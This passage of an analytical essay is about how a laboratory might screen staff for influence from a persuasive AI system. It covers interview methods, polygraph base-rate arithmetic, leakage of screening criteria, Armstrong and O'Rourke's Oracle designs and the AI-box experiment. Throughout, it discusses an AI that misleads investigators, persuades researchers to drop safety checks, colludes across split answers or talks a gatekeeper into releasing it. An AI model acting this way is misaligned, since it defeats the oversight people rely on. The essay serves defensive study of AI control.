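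An agreeable interviewer could therefore reinforce whichever answer the researcher leans toward. If she says that the system didn't affect her, the interviewer may praise her independence and leave her more confident in a mistaken denial. If she wonders aloud whether the system flattered her into dropping her objections, the interviewer may agree and help her build that story. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) found that users and chatbots reinforced each other's false beliefs over long conversations. That study covered only 19 people, all of whom had suffered fairly severe delusions and sent in their transcripts, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens to other people.

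Other experiments show that questioning can protect memory. Dando and Adam (2025), in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, tested 90 mock witnesses. Ten minutes after the event, some gave a short account to a person, some gave one to a chatbot that asked neutral, scripted questions, and the rest gave none. In a full interview a week later, the chatbot group recalled about 57 correct details and the group questioned by a person about 52, compared with 38 for the rest. Neither group made more errors than the witnesses who had given no early account. Retrieving a memory while it is fresh seems to strengthen it, so a few plain questions in the researcher's second month might have helped her remember what she thought then.

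Language models can also do well at asking the questions. *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers* describes an experiment with 78 children aged six to eight who had watched a staged event on video. The children gave less false information when questioned by ChatGPT than by untrained human interviewers. The amount of false information per question did not differ, so ChatGPT may have done better only because it asked fewer questions. Some AI interviewers instead ask repetitive questions, which *InterviewPlayground* (2026) identified as the most common failure in the AI interviews that participants rated worst.

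A laboratory could use a scripted interviewer that gives no feedback, or train a more flexible one to withhold it. *Capturing Inner Experience At Scale* (2026) describes an AI that interviews people about what was in their minds when a beeper went off. Its designers spent much of their effort making it question people where an ordinary model would agree. They have not yet tested whether this makes people's reports more accurate.

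Unlike a human interviewer, even a well-designed AI interviewer exposes the researcher to an AI again, while the panel is trying to learn how the last one affected her. If the interviewer runs on the same model she has been testing, a system with a reason to look safe would be investigating whether it had misled her.

### What happens to the interviewer

A human interviewer's expectations can affect how the person being questioned behaves. In an experiment that Kassin and colleagues describe, some participants committed a mock crime, others did not, and a third group questioned them. Questioners whom the experimenters had led to expect guilt asked more incriminating questions and pressed harder for a confession, which made the suspects sound defensive. People who later heard the recordings judged those suspects guilty even when they were innocent.

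A panel member who expects to find that an AI has influenced a researcher could make her sound as if she is hiding something. If he asks why she stopped opening the logs, she may start justifying herself, and a manager who listens to the recording may take that as a sign of guilt. A friend who expects her to be fine might only ask whether she kept up her usual checks, and accept a yes.

The interviewer's conclusion can then affect how people judge evidence that ought to be independent. Catlin and colleagues cite studies in which knowing about a confession affected experts' judgements of fingerprints and DNA, and note that people may not realise a confession has swayed them. If the panel tells an engineer that the researcher has admitted to being influenced, he may find bias in her test reports that he would otherwise have passed. For this reason, Kassin and colleagues recommend keeping confessions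 from forensic examiners. The laboratory could likewise give her reports to a reviewer who does not know what she told the panel.

Protecting the panel from the researcher's arguments is harder. Her case for fewer checks may have come from the system without her remembering it. The panel would then hear the system's argument from a colleague it trusts, in her own words and with her own examples. Some exposure is unavoidable, because the panel has to hear her reasons to judge them.

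Indirect evidence suggests that an AI's arguments may lose some of their force when a person passes them on in a conversation of ordinary length. In the standardised-testing experiment, a list of the AI's arguments changed opinions less than its writing suggestions did, and the elite debaters gained little from studying the AI's replies. Neither experiment tested whether people convinced by an AI could pass the belief on to someone else.

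*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) cites simulations of such a chain, with AI agents in place of people, in which the agents accepted false information from one another and passed it on. In one simulation, false testimony persisted among honest agents after the agent that introduced it was gone. People have memories, loyalties and suspicions that these programs lack, so the simulations don't show how easily the panel would be misled. They do illustrate why removing the researcher from the decision might come too late if two panel members have already repeated her argument to the managers as their own.

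### Asking without accusing

Critics of accusatory interrogation favor the information-gathering interview, in which the interviewer tries to learn what happened without presuming guilt. He prepares, explains the purpose, asks open questions and lets the person give a full account before raising any contradictions. Police in England and Wales introduced a version called PEACE in 1992, after several notorious wrongful convictions. In 2021 an international group of experts called on governments to replace coercive questioning with interviews based on rapport. Their recommendations are known as the Méndez Principles, after Juan Méndez, a former United Nations torture investigator.

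Catlin and colleagues combined 29 experiments in which mock suspects faced an accusation and the researchers knew who was guilty. The review updates an earlier one led by Christian Meissner, who also worked on this one. The odds that an innocent person would confess were 4.4 times higher in accusatory interviews than in information-gathering ones. If 10 in 100 innocent people would confess in an information-gathering interview, about 33 would confess in an accusatory one. The estimate is rough, with a plausible range from 1.8 to 11, and most participants were American college students with little at stake.

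The experiments also included direct questioning, such as asking people whether they had done it. Information-gathering interviews did not reliably produce fewer false confessions than direct questioning, so most of the protection for innocent people seems to come from leaving out the accusation. But guilty people's odds of confessing were 2.4 times higher in information-gathering interviews than under direct questioning.

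This is a good reason for the panel to drop the accusation. An uninfluenced researcher would then be less likely to convince herself that she had been influenced, and one who was hiding something might be more willing to admit it. The panel could first ask her to describe how she formed her view of the checks, and use the word "influence" only later. It could also avoid telling her which answers it found reassuring.

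But the guilty participants in these experiments generally knew what they had done, and a friendly interview can't get the researcher to disclose an influence she doesn't know about. The method may also increase the panel's exposure to the same influence. An interviewer who builds rapport and lets her talk without interruption will hear the whole case for fewer checks from someone he has been trying to like.

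## The arithmetic of screening many people

A laboratory that worries about one researcher will probably want to interview everyone else who works with the system. Even a careful interview will flag some people whose judgement is fine and pass some whose judgement the system has damaged. How likely a flag or a pass is to be right depends on how often the interview makes each kind of mistake and on the base rate, which is the share of the whole group that the system has influenced in a way that makes their advice less reliable.

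### What a flag or a pass means

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a person is influenced once the panel has her result. In words, it is the number of influenced people who get that result, divided by the number of all people who get it. Let b be the base rate, s the share of influenced people whom the interview flags, and f the share of uninfluenced people whom it flags. Then the probability of influence is

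- after a flag: sb / (sb + f(1 − b))
- after a pass: (1 − s)b / ((1 − s)b + (1 − f)(1 − b)).

The rule is easier to use with odds. The odds of influence after the interview equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the result if the person was influenced divided by its probability if she was not, which is s / f for a flag and (1 − s) / (1 − f) for a pass. A ratio of 1 does not change the odds.

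Suppose an interview flags 80% of influenced people and 10% of everyone else, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 8. If half the group is influenced, a flag raises the odds that a person is influenced from 1:1 to 8:1, a probability of 89%. If only one person in 1,000 is influenced, a flag raises the odds from 1:999 to 8:999, a probability of less than 1%. The questions, the answers and the interviewer's skill could be the same in both groups, because the difference comes from how common influence is in each.

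### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council used this arithmetic in its 2003 report on the polygraph. It imagined testing 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, with a test more accurate than it thought the polygraph could be in practice. The test scores 0.90 on the Council's index of accuracy, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfection. The counts depend heavily on the threshold, which is how strong a reaction must be for someone to fail. The last two columns follow from the Council's counts.

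| Threshold | Spies caught | Spies missed | Loyal employees flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a spy | Chance that a person who passed is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 1 in 201 | 1 in 4,197 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 340 | 1 in 69 | 1 in 1,931 |
| Lenient | 2 | 8 | 39 | 1 in 21 | 1 in 1,245 |

The strict threshold catches most of the spies, but it flags 1,606 people, and security officers can't tell from the test results which eight are spies. The lenient threshold flags only 41 people, but it lets eight spies pass. Passing therefore barely changes an employee's chance of being a spy, which was 1 in 1,000 before the test. A less accurate test, with an index of 0.80, would flag about 3,600 loyal employees in order to catch eight spies.

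The same imagined test looks much better in a criminal investigation. If 10,000 suspects take it and half are guilty, the strict threshold flags 4,000 guilty people and 800 innocent ones, so 83% of those who fail are guilty. An examiner who has seen the polygraph work well on suspects may therefore expect too much of it in screening.

An overall percentage of correct results can be even more misleading. With the lenient threshold, the test gives the correct result for about 99.5% of the 10,000 employees but misses eight of the ten spies. Passing everyone without testing them would give the correct result for 99.9%. In testimony on the Federation of American Scientists website, a witness estimated that a population of 10,000 might contain at most three spies, and claimed 99.99% confidence in decisions to clear people. But on that estimate, an untested employee is already at least 99.97% likely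 not to be a spy.

Agencies seem to prefer lenient thresholds, which flag few people. The US Defense Department reported that 290 of 8,784 people, about 3%, reacted significantly or disclosed something substantial in counterintelligence examinations. The National Research Council calculated that a programme with so few positive results would catch 48% of serious violators if the test had an accuracy index of 0.90, and 25% if the index was 0.80.

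Examiners may apply different thresholds even when they think they are using the same one. In a 1981 experiment, six experienced interpreters read the polygraph charts of 30 people, half of them guilty of a mock crime, and rated their confidence in each person's guilt on an eight-step scale. If all six had used the same step as the cutoff, one would have flagged 27% of the innocent people and another 76%. The laboratory's panel has no charts or agreed scale, so its members could easily differ as much over what counts as a worrying answer.

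### A thousand people who use an AI

Spies know that they are spies, while a person whom an AI has influenced may not know it. An invented example shows how much difference this makes. A laboratory interviews 1,000 staff, of whom 20 are influenced. Five of the 20 know it and lie, and the other 15 sincerely deny it. The interview flags 80% of liars, which is optimistic given the research on lie detection, and 10% of people who are sincere, whether or not they are right. On average, it flags

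- 4 of the 5 liars (5 × 0.80)
- 1.5 of the 15 who are unaware (15 × 0.10)
- 98 of the 980 who are not influenced (980 × 0.10).

Questioning flags 103.5 people in total, of whom 5.5 are influenced. The chance that a flagged person is influenced is 5.5 / 103.5, or 5.3%. The other 896.5 people pass, and 14.5 of them are influenced. A pass lowers the probability of influence from 2% to 14.5 / 896.5, or about 1.6%.

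The likelihood ratio for a flag would be 8 if every influenced person were lying. Here the interview flags only 5.5 of the 20 influenced people, or 27.5%, so the ratio falls to 2.75. The ratio for a pass is 0.81, which is close to 1, where the odds would not change. The result depends mostly on how many of the 20 are unaware of the influence.

| Unaware, out of 20 influenced | People flagged | Influenced people among them | Probability of influence after a flag | Probability of influence after a pass |
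|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 114 | 16 | 14% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 107 | 9 | 8.4% | 1.2% |
| 15 | 103.5 | 5.5 | 5.3% | 1.6% |
| 20 | 100 | 2 | 2% | 2% |

In the bottom row, the interview does no better than picking a tenth of the laboratory's staff at random. Even in the top row, where the interview performs best, about six in seven of the people it flags have not been influenced.

The base rate of 2% is also a guess. Influence could be more common than spying, because people don't have to decide to be influenced, and one system may have pushed the whole staff in the same direction. The persuasion experiments can't be used to estimate the rate, since they measured average shifts in opinion and not the share of people whose judgement suffered. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 are influenced and three-quarters of them are unaware of it. A flagged person then has a 54% chance of being influenced, which is useful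 to know. But 26% of the people who pass are influenced too, so relying on a clearance is more dangerous when the base rate is high.

The laboratory also could not work out the base rate by counting flags. In the original example, it would expect 103.5 flags if 20 people were influenced and 100 if none were. Chance could easily move the count by ten in either direction.

### Asking the same question again

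A natural response to a weak test is to repeat it. If the researcher passes ten interviews, the panel might treat each pass as independent evidence and multiply the odds by 0.81 each time, which would lower the probability of influence from 2% to about 0.2%.

This calculation is wrong because the first few interviews catch nearly all the liars, leaving few for later interviews to find. Each further interview flags a tenth of both the unaware and the uninfluenced people, so the ratio between the two groups stays the same. Once a person has passed three interviews, the probability that they are influenced is about 1.5%, or 15 unaware people for every 980 who are not influenced, and passing more interviews will not reduce it.

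Even this assumes that each interview flags sincere people at random, independently of earlier interviews. In practice, a person who hesitates whenever she talks about herself will probably hesitate in every interview, and one who believes a false account of how she formed her view will sincerely repeat it each time. Because their results are correlated, repeated interviews provide less information than the same number of independent ones would.

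Statisticians can express this as an effective number of independent tests. Suppose the panel gives each of n interviews a score and takes the average, and the errors in any two scores have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average is then only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent interviews. With ten interviews and a correlation of 0.5, this is 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8. A hundred interviews would still be worth slightly less than two.

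Repeating a polygraph test can achieve little, even with a liar. The National Research Council considered what would have happened if Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, had taken tests like the FBI's three times during 15 years of spying. It concluded that he would probably have escaped detection until he had done considerable damage. It estimated that if 1% of people failed a test with an accuracy index of 0.80, each test would catch 13% of spies. Three independent tests would catch about 34%, and fewer if whatever helped a spy pass the first test also helped him pass the others.

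Adding examiners has a similar weakness. Averaging several examiners' judgements can improve accuracy if they judge separately. Examiners who see earlier verdicts first will agree more often, but the Council thought their final decision would probably be less accurate. If examiners discuss the researcher's answers before anyone has written down a judgement, they could reach a unanimous verdict that is little better as evidence than one person's opinion.

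Combining tests helps more when their mistakes have different causes. An appendix to the National Research Council's report describes two ways to combine them. Suppose that each of two independent tests catches 80% of liars and wrongly flags 10% of sincere people. If the panel acts on a flag from either test, it catches 96% of liars and wrongly flags 19% of sincere people. If it acts only when both tests flag someone, it catches 64% and wrongly flags 1%. If both tests look for lies, neither rule distinguishes people who were influenced without knowing it from people who were not influenced. The Council found no serious research on combining tests in this way for security screening.

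### Prisoners back from Korea

The United States had to judge whether thousands of soldiers returning from captivity in the Korean War had come under the enemy's influence. Their captors had tried to indoctrinate them, and 21 American prisoners refused to go home when the fighting ended in 1953. According to the Korean War Educator, a website about the war, 4,418 others returned to military control. Intelligence officers questioned returning prisoners, the Army kept case files on them, and prosecutors later brought charges against some.

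The 21 had made their choice openly, so the difficult cases were among the men who came back. Newspapers and magazines tended to divide them into two groups. Time contrasted the "progressives" and informers of earlier reports with "reactionaries" who had resisted indoctrination at Camp Three on the Yalu River. One corporal explained that he and the others claimed to know nothing and kept quiet when their captors accused them of something. This took courage, but a man with something to hide could have used the same tactic on American interrogators.

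The number of suspects from such a screening is a poor guide to how many men the camps had changed. Suppose, for illustration, that interrogators wrongly suspected 5% of the men whose loyalties had not changed. They would have had about 220 suspects even if indoctrination had changed nobody. To correct for this, the military would have needed to know how often its interrogators were wrong, but it had no independent way to tell which men had changed.

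Prosecutions, by contrast, measured conduct, since a court-martial needs evidence of what a man did. A count of convictions could therefore include a hungry prisoner who signed a propaganda statement without believing it, if the authorities thought his offence serious enough. It would leave out a prisoner who came to believe what the camp's instructors taught him but never broke military law.

These ambiguities allowed a long dispute about what the prisoners' conduct showed. *POW* (1955), an official report by the Defense Advisory Committee on Prisoners of War, judged their record favourably as a whole. It also answered complaints that the armed services had differed in how they treated returning men. A service that pursued conduct another overlooked would have had more suspects even if its men had behaved no worse. Later in the decade the journalist Eugene Kinkead portrayed collaboration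 as widespread and blamed failings in the soldiers and their training. The sociologist Albert Biderman attacked that interpretation in his 1963 book *March to Calumny*.

The committee's main practical proposal was a code of conduct for soldiers taken prisoner, which President Dwight Eisenhower signed in August 1955. The code led to training for captivity. A laboratory could similarly prepare staff before they work with a persuasive AI system, though the experiments with warnings had mixed results.

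### What each mistake costs

The laboratory could lose its best-informed adviser on the system because of a false positive. The National Research Council noted that wrongly rejecting a job applicant usually harms an employer less than wrongly sidelining an employee, who has skills learned on the job and may be hard to replace. The harm can also spread to colleagues. A commission led by William Webster, a former FBI director, reported that the CIA once had "several hundred unresolved polygraph cases", which left officers effectively suspended, sometimes for years, and badly damaged morale.

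The harm from a false negative varies much more. Many of the 139 Americans charged with spying between 1940 and 1994 were low-level employees who needed money and naively tried to sell secrets, but a well-placed spy could do enormous damage. An influenced researcher may likewise do little harm if three engineers independently repeat her work, but a great deal if managers drop safety checks on her word alone.

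In the example with 20 influenced people, 5.5 of the 103.5 people flagged are influenced and 98 are not. Acting on every flag makes sense only if failing to act on an influenced person does at least 18 times as much harm as acting on an uninfluenced one. Removing everyone flagged from their projects would probably not meet that condition, because the laboratory would lose 98 uninfluenced people to stop five or six influenced ones. Asking a colleague to repeat each flagged person's most important analysis could easily meet it. The National Research Council similarly advised agencies that still used polygraph screening to treat a failed test only as a reason for detailed investigation, not as grounds for action against an employee.

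A weak test can be useful as a first filter if a better test follows it. Doctors use mammograms this way, accepting many false alarms because a biopsy can settle most of them. The Council found no comparable follow-up test for the polygraph. A filter should also miss few cases, because people who pass it usually get no further attention. The interview in the invented example misses 14.5 of the 20 influenced people. The 103.5 people it flags include the other 5.5, compared with about two in a random group of the same size.

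The laboratory might do better to start with the people most at risk, such as those who have used the system most. The US Energy Department cut its polygraph screening programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing fewer people reduces the total number of false positives, but each truthful person tested is still just as likely to fail, as the National Research Council pointed out about a similar proposal for the FBI. A flag is more likely to be correct only if the smaller group has a higher base rate. People with access to secrets may not be much more likely to be spies. People heavily exposed to a persuasive AI are plausibly much more likely to have been influenced by it, although they may also understand its faults better.

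Screening can also deter people, even when the test is poor. The National Research Council compared this with a window sticker that falsely advertises a burglar alarm. It had heard that Soviet handlers told John Walker, a US Navy officer who spied for them, to avoid promotion to any post that required a polygraph. The council found no direct research on how well polygraph screening deters spies, but thought unpredictable testing would probably deter them more than testing at fixed intervals.

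Believing that a test works can also lead people to confess. In one experiment, researchers secretly gave students information about how to answer a classroom test. When questioned while attached to a fake lie detector, 13 of 20 students admitted receiving the information, compared with one of 20 questioned without the device.

Both effects depend on people knowing that they have something to hide, but the prospect of an interview might still improve an unaware researcher's working habits. If she knows that a reviewer may ask on any day which raw logs she opened that week, she has a reason to keep opening them. But much depends on how the laboratory treats the answers, because staff who see a colleague lose her project for saying "I'm not sure" may decide that it is safer to say no.

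## What secrecy protects and what it costs

Staff can learn what the panel is looking for by watching what happens to people after their interviews. If a colleague loses her project after admitting that she relied on the system's summaries, the others know not to admit the same thing. One of them may also tell the system about it while asking for help with an email. The laboratory therefore has a reason to keep parts of its screening secret from both its staff and the system.

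A company may also want to restrict the system's output, since text that never reaches a person can't influence her, and to limit what rival companies and the public learn about the system or the screening. A locked folder or a rule against discussing a project can serve any of these purposes, but it also makes mistakes harder for other people to find.

### Keeping the system's words from people

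The simplest restriction is need-to-know access, which lets people see only what their work requires. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes its approach in *How we protect confidential information* (2026). METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can generate or read its output, and staff refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". METR restricts access to prevent leaks, but this also limits how many people the model could influence.

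A laboratory could also seal transcripts, keeping a full record of the researcher's conversations with the system but letting others read it only for a stated reason. But if she repeats one of the system's arguments in a memo, it still reaches her readers, and they can't see where it came from.

A stricter approach limits what the system can say. A bit is the information in one answer to a yes-or-no question. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible answers, so k bits can select among at most 2^k messages. Five bits allow 32 messages, and ten allow 1,024. However much an AI knows about persuasion, with five bits it can only pick one of 32 messages, and its operators can read them all beforehand.

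Nobody could check every possible message in ordinary prose. In the experiment with elite debaters, the AI wrote replies of nearly 300 words. Even with a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 1,000^300 sequences of 300 words, enough to encode about 3,000 bits. Most of them are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still far too numerous to check.

### Two designs for a safer adviser

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) worked out two ways to restrict an Oracle, an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. They assumed that the Oracle was arbitrarily intelligent, wanted to escape, and could give at least one answer that would eventually lead people to release it.

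Their low-bandwidth Oracle has to choose from a short list of answers that its operators believe are safe. The list might be the companies on a stock exchange, and the operators might reward the Oracle according to how well the company it picks performs over the next week. This method suits some questions better than others. The Oracle can make its own stock forecast come true, for instance, if investors buy the company it names.

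Several short answers can also add up to a long one. Suppose the operators trust no message longer than five bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs ten bits. They might ask one Oracle for the first five bits and a second Oracle for the rest. Two harmless halves could combine into a dangerous message, and the Oracles would have an incentive to cooperate if nobody could check the first half until the second arrived. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend checking and rewarding each answer before asking for the next. Each Oracle must also optimize only for the reward for its next answer, because otherwise it could spread a harmful message over many questions. The laboratory's researcher has received long answers from one system for six months, each building on the last.

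If her managers ask the system whether they can safely drop a check and allow it only "yes" or "no", it has no room to flatter them or argue, but a false "yes" still does harm as soon as they act on it. The reward discourages false answers only when somebody can find out later whether the answer was right.

The counterfactual Oracle can give long answers, but it earns a reward only when nobody reads them. It works like this:

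1. The operators ask about something they can measure later, such as how many of next week's tests will fail.
2. The Oracle answers, and a random draw decides whether people will see the answer. Usually they will.
3. If people will see it, the operators first shut the Oracle down without a reward, and then read the answer.
4. If nobody will see it, an automatic system stores the answer, waits for the true figure and rewards the Oracle according to how close it came.

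In symbols, the reward is I × S(F, o), where I is 1 if nobody sees the answer and 0 if somebody does, F is the true figure, o is the Oracle's answer, and S is a score such as −(F − o)². The average of this score is highest when o equals the expected value of F. Since the reward is 0 whenever somebody sees the answer, the Oracle does best by giving the value it would expect F to have if nobody ever read the answer. It gains nothing by manipulating a reader, because its answer is scored only when nobody reads it.

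The drawback is that the answer describes what would happen if nobody saw it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. They made published predictions partly self-fulfilling. For example, a company that would otherwise have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when nobody saw its forecasts, but its predictions stayed wrong when people did see them.

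Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual Oracle could forecast test failures for the researcher, but it could not draft her analysis, because no automatic system could reliably score a draft. Training with human raters instead relies on people reading the answers, so the system gets a higher reward for pleasing them. The counterfactual Oracle would remove an incentive for manipulation, as long as the system can't manipulate the automatic scoring. An honest but mistaken answer could still mislead her.

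### What a verdict gives away

Information also flows from the panel to the system. The researcher might tell the system about her interview, or a panel member might use the system to tidy his notes. A colleague the system has already persuaded might deliberately pass on what he knows.

A bare pass or fail reveals little about the panel's criterion. Suppose somebody wants to find out which of 1,024 possible criteria the panel is using. Each verdict carries at most one bit, so it can at best rule out half of the possibilities, and ten verdicts could identify the criterion. For ten to be enough, the person would have to arrange each interview so that half of the remaining criteria would lead to a pass, and the panel would have to apply its criterion without error. If nine people in ten pass, a verdict carries less than half a bit on average.

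The questions reveal far more. Someone who has spent an hour being interviewed can repeat most of them, and may ask the system what the panel was trying to find out. Reassurances can also reveal information. METR warns its staff that confirming they *don't* have access to something "reveals information by exclusion". Similarly, if the panel tells five of six colleagues that it has no concerns about them, the sixth may infer that the panel suspects them. METR also warns about sensitive words in calendar entries, which a screen outside a meeting room may display.

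Machine-learning researchers have studied a similar kind of leakage. A developer normally sets aside some data, called a holdout set, to test whether a program has learned a real pattern or only the quirks of its training data. This works the first time, but if the developer keeps adjusting the program in response to the results and retesting it on the same data, the program gradually comes to fit the quirks of the holdout set as well.

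Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* by giving random labels to examples with 10,000 random attributes each, so no program could truly do better than 50%. An imaginary analyst picked 500 attributes that seemed to predict the labels and used the holdout set to confirm each choice. When she tested her finished program on the same holdout set, it appeared to be more than 63% accurate.

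Competitions have the same problem when entrants can submit repeatedly and see their scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, note that organisers often round the scores and limit how often people can submit. They propose a leaderboard that gives an entrant a new score only when a submission improves on the entrant's best. But *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that defeats this leaderboard when the hidden data set is small, because even the best score reveals too much about the data.

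Dwork and colleagues also limit how much an analyst can be misled by reusing a holdout set. If everything she has learned from the set fits into k bits, she can have received at most 2^k different messages, so her chance of being fooled is at most 2^k times what it would have been on fresh data. In screening, suppose an influenced person who prepares without inside information has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing a test. After she has seen ten pass-or-fail verdicts, her chance is at most 1,024 in 10,000, or about 10%. This guarantee is useful only if the test was very good before anything leaked. In the example with 1,000 staff, 14.5 of every 20 influenced people already pass the interview, so a single leaked verdict raises the limit above 100%.

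A series of pass/fail verdicts reveals less when failures are rare. One method from Dwork and colleagues reports only whether each check succeeded and stops answering after a fixed number of failures. Without that limit, 100 verdicts can come out in 2^100 ways, which is 100 bits of information. If the method stops after two failures, only 5,051 results are possible, which is just over 12 bits. A panel that passes nearly everyone would likewise reveal little about its criteria, but it might also catch few of the people who had been influenced.

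A system could come to fit the panel's test without anybody intending it. Suppose the developers try several versions of the system and drop any whose users the panel flags. The remaining versions will include some that leave people's judgement alone and others that affect it in ways the panel doesn't notice. If the developers repeat this often enough, passing the interview will become weaker and weaker evidence about the system's influence, just as the analyst's 63% was no evidence about her program.

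### A method that can survive disclosure

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key stays secret. Security engineers now call this Kerckhoffs's principle. So many people have to know the method that it won't stay secret for long, and replacing it is slow and expensive, whereas a key is easy to change.

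A fixed list of interview questions fails this standard, because anyone who learns the list knows the whole test. The laboratory could instead announce that each month, after the researcher has handed in all her analyses, it will pick one at random for another engineer to repeat from the raw data. She and the system would know everything about the method except which analysis the laboratory will pick, so the only way to prepare would be to get all of them right.

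Some interviewing methods need only partial secrecy. An interviewer can admit to holding back evidence, as long as the researcher doesn't know which records he has. But a liar who expects hidden evidence will be more careful about what she denies. The laboratory should also assume that the system has information about such methods, because researchers have published descriptions of them and developers train language models on huge amounts of public text.

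The principle doesn't require the panel to publish everything. A secret question bank may still make cheating harder, especially if the panel replaces questions often, but it would be a mistake to rely on the questions staying secret.

### The AI-box experiment

The best-known claim that a person can be talked out of a firm decision by text rests on conversations that outsiders have never seen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, devised the AI-box experiment to answer people who thought they could safely keep such an AI in a sealed computer because they could always refuse to let it out. He offered to play the AI in a private text chat while one of them played the gatekeeper.

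The first two games took place in 2002, with Nathan Russell as gatekeeper in March and David McFadzean in July. Yudkowsky promised to pay Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they kept him in, but both let him out. The only rules agreed in advance were secrecy and a minimum of two hours.

Yudkowsky then wrote a fuller set of rules for future games:

- The AI player may lie and use any argument or form of pressure within the story, but may not offer or threaten anything in the real world.
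- The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking him into typing the words doesn't count.
- The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up, but may resist in any way he likes, including by being illogical or dropping out of character.
- If the gatekeeper asks to test something in the story, such as a cure for cancer, the AI player decides the result.
- Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome, unless both agree.

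In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky reported three more games, played after people offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first and lost the other two, bringing his total to three wins and two losses. He then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. His only hint about his method was that there was no clever trick and he "just did it the hard way".

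Yudkowsky kept the winning argument secret because readers who saw it would say that it wouldn't have worked on them. They might be right, but a persuader facing them would have tried something else. As long as sceptics don't know what happened to the gatekeeper, he wrote, "they can't argue themselves into believing it wouldn't happen to them". Secrecy also spares the players embarrassment. In the discussion of *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, one of the two players in a later game said that their conversation would have been different if they had not expected it to stay private.

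The same secrecy leaves outsiders unable to check why a gatekeeper gave in. One commenter on that post pointed out that a gatekeeper's announcement is "rather little evidence" that the AI player persuaded him. The AI player might have bribed him, or he might have wanted others to take the danger seriously. Another commenter wondered whether gatekeepers who won easily were less likely to write about it, which would make losses look more common than they are. Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

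Sometimes a third person has read the log of a game. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reported one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI, and a reader confirmed having read the second game's log and found that the players had kept to the rules. This helps, though most people know no more about the reader than about the players. The commenter who doubted the announcements suggested that someone both sides trust read the log and publicly answer a few set questions, such as whether there had been a bribe. This would reveal very little information and keep the players' arguments private.

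Hal Finney, who read Yudkowsky's rules, suggested letting other people question the gatekeeper in public before the game and publishing the conversation. That record would have shown outsiders how firmly he held his view before the game, but they would still have had to take the players' word for what changed it. If the claim is true, one of those players had just talked the other out of something he had been sure of, which is the same reason the laboratory's panel doubts its researcher's word.

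### What AI companies keep apart

Since 2025, AI companies have described some of their own secrecy, mostly as protection against theft. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* lists measures to protect its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Two people have to authorise access to the weights, and Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that store them. Like the short list of answers, this limits bandwidth, but it is meant to stop someone from copying the model, not to stop the model from persuading anyone.

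OpenAI reportedly adopted a need-to-know policy called "information tenting". While the company was developing its o1 model, codenamed "Strawberry", only employees with clearance could discuss it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which relays a Financial Times report. "You either had everything or nothing", one person told the Financial Times, as quoted in Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. The company has since refined the policy.

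Outsiders still can't easily tell how strict the compartments are. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anyone with access to its main code repository could see the details of many unrelated projects. The company replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, according to the Reuters story, which NDTV carried as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. Both statements could be true, and readers can't check either.

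In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, roughly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the design of Anthropic's models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may say publicly that it thinks a redaction was unjustified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

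The company says it can't publish everything because some of its safety information would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the company compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks.

### People who can no longer object

A similar arrangement could help the laboratory's panel. Because outsiders knew what polygraph examiners ask and how they score the answers, they were able to show that polygraph screening is weak. If the panel keeps its criteria entirely secret, it could use a worthless criterion for years. An outside reviewer who sees the criteria and the case files could find the mistake without making either public. But a reviewer who works inside the laboratory for months, reads the system's output and hears the staff's arguments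 becomes another trusted person exposed to the system.

Compartments also reduce the number of colleagues who might notice that the researcher has changed. Suppose, for illustration, that each colleague who regularly discusses her work with her has a 10% chance of noticing a change in her judgement and mentioning it. If they notice independently, the chance that at least one does so is 88% with 20 colleagues and 27% with three. A larger group would also raise more false alarms and expose more people to the system. But the three people in a small compartment probably all use the same system, so their views may shift together and none of them may notice anything odd in hers.

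Secrecy also makes everyday work harder. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that tenting frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. An engineer who can't ask what a neighbouring team is doing is also unlikely to spot a mistake in its test results.

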